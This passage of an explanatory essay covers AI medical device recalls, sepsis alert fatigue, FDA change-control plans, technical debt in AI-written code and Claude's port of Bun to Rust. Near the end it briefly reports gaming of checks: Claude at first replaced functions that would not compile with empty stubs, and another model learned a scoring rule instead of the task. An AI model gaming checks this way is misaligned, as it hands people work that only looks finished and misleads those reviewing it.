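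Lee and colleagues report that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for comparable devices of all kinds. The comparison is shaky because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 couldn't have had a recall in its third year. Their survival analysis accounts for this and still shows an early peak. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and another 3.1% over the following two years, so the risk in the first year was roughly twice the yearly average for the next two.

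Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. For example, if 4 in 100 devices with reported validation were recalled, that ratio would mean about 10 in 100 of the others were. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Large companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults. A recall depends on somebody noticing a problem, so a faulty device may have no recalls if nobody checks it.

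A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall, after a median of 458 days. Devices without information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with published studies, but plausible values ranged from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing evidence is associated with more recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the earlier study's numbers. Both studies also count faults unrelated to a model, such as overheating.

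### Alerts, silence and trust

People who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding, which clinicians call alert fatigue. At Michigan in 2018 and 2019, only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. At that rate, a nurse who checked ten flagged patients had a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) of finding that none had sepsis.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so the model produced 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up. If a check takes ten minutes, that is over six hours of work for each of those patients. The work is worthwhile if it saves a life, but an earlier warning doesn't always do that, and nurses have other patients to look after.

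Relying on the model would also have been a mistake, because the absence of an alert was barely reassuring. Among patients the model didn't flag, 5.4% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

The new version still produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff must handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the rest more accurate.

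These figures measure how much reason clinicians had to trust the alerts. The sepsis studies did not record how often clinicians acted on the alerts or whether they believed them, so they did not measure how lost trust affects a later tool. The circumstances do suggest a risk, because the four health systems changed only the model behind their alerts, and a nurse who had learned to dismiss the old alerts would have received better ones in the same form. In 2020 Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company developing AI for retinal disease, made a plausible forecast of a backlash if people had bad experiences with medical AI.

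In interviews in Thailand, Beede and colleagues found nurses who hoped the system would back up their own readings, because doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one said. A nurse in that position may be reluctant to challenge the model when it is wrong, and is likely to resent it when it rejects a picture she can read. Beede and colleagues documented the resentment but did not measure over-reliance.

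A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom is in a weaker position than either group, because no clinician checks the answer before the patient sees it and no hospital record later shows whether it was right. The hospital results therefore can't give a failure rate for consumer AI, but they do show that a company's own test can mislead professionals who have good reason to check it.

### What regulators require before a change

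Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues note that this doesn't require a prospective test on people. A model tested only on old data can therefore enter clinics without the kind of test that revealed the rejected photographs in Thailand. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

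A separate difficulty is that developers want to retrain models already in service. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company describe future changes in its application, and how it will test them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the company can then make the covered changes without a new application for each. For example, the maker of an eye model might plan to retrain it for two new cameras and release the result only if it catches 90% of severe cases in 1,000 new pictures from each. Teaching the model to detect a second disease would probably need a new application.

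Such a plan separates experiments from production better than most of the practices described so far. The company has to set the passing mark before it knows the result, whereas OpenAI released its flattering model after weighing good metrics against testers' unease. But the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a plan covers only changes that the company makes. A clinic that buys a different camera or takes longer over blood tests can alter a model's performance without any change to the model itself.

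Research rules sometimes protect patients better than product rules do. Patients were probably safer in Google's study in Thailand than in hospitals using the sepsis model. The Thai study was registered, patients agreed to take part, and a specialist checked every image. The sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals as a feature of their record software, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally.

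The line is hardest to draw when a hospital builds a model and uses it on its own patients, as the insurer's analyst did with claims. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

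Rules for medical devices that use generative AI, including language models, are still unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess these devices before launch and monitor them afterwards. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's proposal to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under that proposal, a sepsis model that only alerts a nurse would be rated riskier if a hospital let it order antibiotics, even if the model itself didn't change.

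## Code written by AI, and whether it makes repair cheaper

People wrote most of the code in the studies and failures described so far. By May 2026, Claude Code was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own codebase, according to a company figure quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* An agent can write something like the insurer's claims notebook in an afternoon, and it can also split that notebook into tested modules. Whether technical debt grows or shrinks depends on which of these jobs agents speed up more, and on how much more code people produce when it takes so little effort.

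### Evidence that debt is growing

In the widest survey of the question, *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on technical debt in code written with language models. They conclude that such code mostly adds to familiar kinds of debt, in code, design and documentation. They also name a new kind, "fast-integration debt", which builds up when teams put speed before quality in adding generated code. They say this leads to weak governance and higher maintenance costs.

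Only 31 of the 104 sources are academic. The other 73 are sources such as blogs, forum posts and industry reports, which Ehsani and colleagues included because academic work takes time to appear. Blog posts are a good guide to what developers worry about, but bloggers read one another, and developers whose generated code caused no trouble have little reason to write about it, so we can't tell from the review how common the problem is. Ehsani and colleagues also found no standard benchmark or measure for this kind of debt, so their sources didn't all measure the same thing.

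The company GitClear analysed 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024 and found increases in duplicated code and in code that developers changed again soon after writing it, and a large drop in reuse. For the first time, copied and pasted code exceeded code that developers had reorganised for reuse. The timing fits the spread of AI assistants, but comparing years can't separate their effect from anything else that changed.

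A study by He and colleagues (2026), which a later paper summarises, has a better design. It covers 806 GitHub projects and compares how projects changed after adopting the AI code editor Cursor with how other projects changed over the same time. Adopters added code much faster, but automatic checkers also raised substantially more warnings, and the code became more complex. Some of that may only reflect faster growth, since a bigger project collects more warnings even if each line is as good as before, but maintainers still have to deal with them.

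### Code that nobody on the team understands

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, all of whom were building agents for software work, and then surveyed 80 more. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said agents had sped up their own programming, and none reported a slowdown. One interviewee said product managers now build a demo before writing any requirements, because it takes so little effort.

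Reading the code has not sped up in the same way. One interviewee used to see a few hundred lines of changes in a week, now sees 10,000 or 20,000, and said that people had started to give up. If a careful reviewer gets through 400 lines an hour, 20,000 lines take 50 hours, more than a working week. The way agents write code makes reviewing it harder. Interviewees described very long functions, new conditions added on top of old ones, and one case where the same thousand lines appeared twice because the agent had never removed the old version.

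Lyu and colleagues say a team takes on *comprehension debt* when it knowingly accepts code because it works, before anyone can explain it or change it safely. The oversight debt in the insurer's notebook is different, because the analyst who deleted the incomplete rows knew why, and an engineer could have asked. If an agent had written that line, perhaps nobody would ever have known the reason. An agent can explain what a line does, but one interviewee pointed out that the reasons behind a design are often not in the code, and developers learn them by asking each other.

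Some teams handed maintenance back to the agent, giving it the bug and re-running the tests on whatever it changed. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the study's 12 practices. Other teams kept the specifications and tests and were prepared to regenerate the code from them, which 67.1% rated effective. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies and all of them build agents for a living, so their enthusiasm may not be typical, which makes their doubts about maintenance more persuasive.

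### What the experiments found

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to work on. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some of them added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, new participants each received one of those solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

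The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether the solution they received had been written with or without AI. Borg and colleagues measured quality with a score that drops for known signs of trouble, such as deeply nested conditions, and with the share of the code that tests cover. Neither measure differed significantly. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with an AI assistant, but participants worked the way they already preferred, so the difference may partly reflect who chose AI.

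The result is good evidence against the idea that AI assistance makes each piece of code worse, but it isn't evidence about comprehension debt. The trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the first group mostly directed the assistant and presumably understood what they submitted. Each participant also worked on one feature, whereas the interviewees' trouble came from months of changes that nobody had read.

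In a better-known trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and allowed AI on a randomly chosen half or so. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026 METR reported newer data, in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered these data unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

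The original result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. The gap between developers' impressions of their speed and their measured times still matters, because the 16 people who told Lyu and colleagues that they were faster were also giving impressions.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The best evidence that repair is getting easier is a rewrite that nobody would previously have attempted. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, has 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes porting all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, using an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic owns Bun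 and employs him, so he had reason to present the project favorably.

He first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For the full run, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. None of the code worked at first. The copies divided up the roughly 16,000 errors the compiler listed, then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

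The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares the AI cost to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company, so using AI was roughly three times cheaper and about 33 times faster. Neither figure includes the work after the port was finished. The first stable version, Bun 1.4 (2026), appeared 98 days later, on 20 August, though the team also used that time to add features.

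Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code could show that a million new lines, which nobody had reviewed, were correct. He is right that the tests couldn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one case, the agent set a limit to 64 as a placeholder until a later phase of the work and noted this in a comment, but the limit was never raised in that phase. This reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

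But the tests' task was easier than Kelley implies, because they had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and Rust's compiler dealt with many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. Users' experience so far supports Sumner. Claude Code switched to the new version in June, and Willison found it inside his own copy a month later. The hosting company Prisma tested the new version for the leaks and connection failures it had experienced with the old one, and the new version passed.

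One participant in a Zig forum discussion of *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argued that the $160,000 had bought more technical debt, because the code still reads like Zig and making it proper Rust will take more paid work. Sumner accepts part of this. About 4% of the new code sits in blocks where Rust's memory checks are switched off, and he expects that share to fall. The team is in a better position than when it started because it can do that work piece by piece on a program that already runs.

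### Proofs for 123 libraries

Agents can also repair old code by proving things about it. A formal proof of a program is a chain of logical steps that a program called a proof checker can verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years. With the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for testing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

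Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes, but they can't cover every possible input. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, the project automatically turned the existing tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

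Nobody has to read 180 million lines of proof if a checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still have to read the statement being proved. The insurer's nightly script ran without an error while it dropped 20 claims a day, so a proof that it never crashes would have been true but would not have revealed the missing claims.

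### Why these tasks suited AI

In both projects, software could judge the result.

| Project | What the result had to match |
| --- | --- |
| Bun | The old program, and a suite with over a million automatic checks |
| Anthropic and Theorem | A formal statement for each library |
| The insurer's claims model | Handlers' past decisions, some of them wrong |

Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls existing code the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users deal with. An agent porting a program therefore starts with a full description of what to build, which someone building a new program does not have.

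Gergely warns that migrations like this go quickly only when a project is as well engineered as Bun. Kelley, who has read the same code, calls it "hacks on top of hacks". They can both be partly right, because the rewrite depended much more on Bun's tests than on tidy code. Most prototypes have neither, so they would probably be slower to migrate. When time is short, this suggests writing tests first, since an agent can tidy messy code later if it has good tests.

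The same method would go wrong at the insurer. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to turn the analyst's notebook into a nightly script, and to keep working until the script gives the same results as the notebook on the old claims. The agent succeeds, so the script deletes every claim without a diagnosis code, as the notebook did. Somebody still has to add the rule that every claim must reach either the payment system or a handler.

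An agent can move the weights of an insurer's claims model to new software and check that every score is unchanged. Once the insurer wants a better model, the old scores are no longer the right answers. No rule gives the right decision on each claim, so the agent can only compare the new model with handlers' decisions. If handlers were wrong on 3% of the test claims, a model that decided every claim correctly would agree with them on 97%, and an agent told to raise that figure would have to make the model repeat the handlers' mistakes.

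Agents exploit weak targets. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. He noticed, and the tests would have failed on the empty functions anyway. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed described a model that scored very well on one function but gave terrible results, because it had learned the scoring rules.

The database developer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people who can build a way to verify the result can get AI to refine complex software until it works. He also thinks people undersell the Bun rewrite when they call it simple because the agents had the old program to compare against. He is probably right about software. For a learned model, building the verification is most of the problem, and the teams in the interview studies spent months on it.

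### The break-even rule with cheaper repair

In the earlier calculation, tidying the notebook early saved time only if the prototype had more than a 25% chance of surviving. Coding agents change how long both early and late tidying take. The figures below are invented and assume that agents cut early tidying to one day.

| Case | Tidy at the start | Tidy later | Harm meanwhile | Early tidying saves time if survival is above |
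| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before coding agents | 10 days | 40 days | none | 25% |
| Both jobs ten times cheaper | 1 day | 4 days | none | 25% |
| Later tidying falls further | 1 day | 1.2 days | none | 83% |
| The same, but the rough version goes live | 1 day | 1.2 days | 60 days | 1.6% |

If agents cut the cost of both jobs by the same factor, the rule doesn't change, though the choice matters less. If they handle a messy notebook almost as easily as a clean one, it makes sense to leave nearly every prototype rough. Tidying a prototype later could even become cheaper than tidying it now, if next year's models can do the job for less.

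A quicker cleanup doesn't excuse a rough launch. As the last row shows, it doesn't reduce the harm, which depends on how many claims the script loses before somebody notices. Launching without the cleanup is also much harder to justify now that it would take about a day instead of 40.

The calculation also assumes somebody cleans up the code. One organisation in the study by Lyu and colleagues expected its AI-written code to grow from about four million lines a year to 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. If the same share of lines needs repair, and each repair costs a third of what it did, as with Bun, the total cost still rises 15-fold. Many of those lines may be throwaway experiments that never need repair, but someone has to know which ones. One interviewee knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but carried on because the deadline left no time to remove it.
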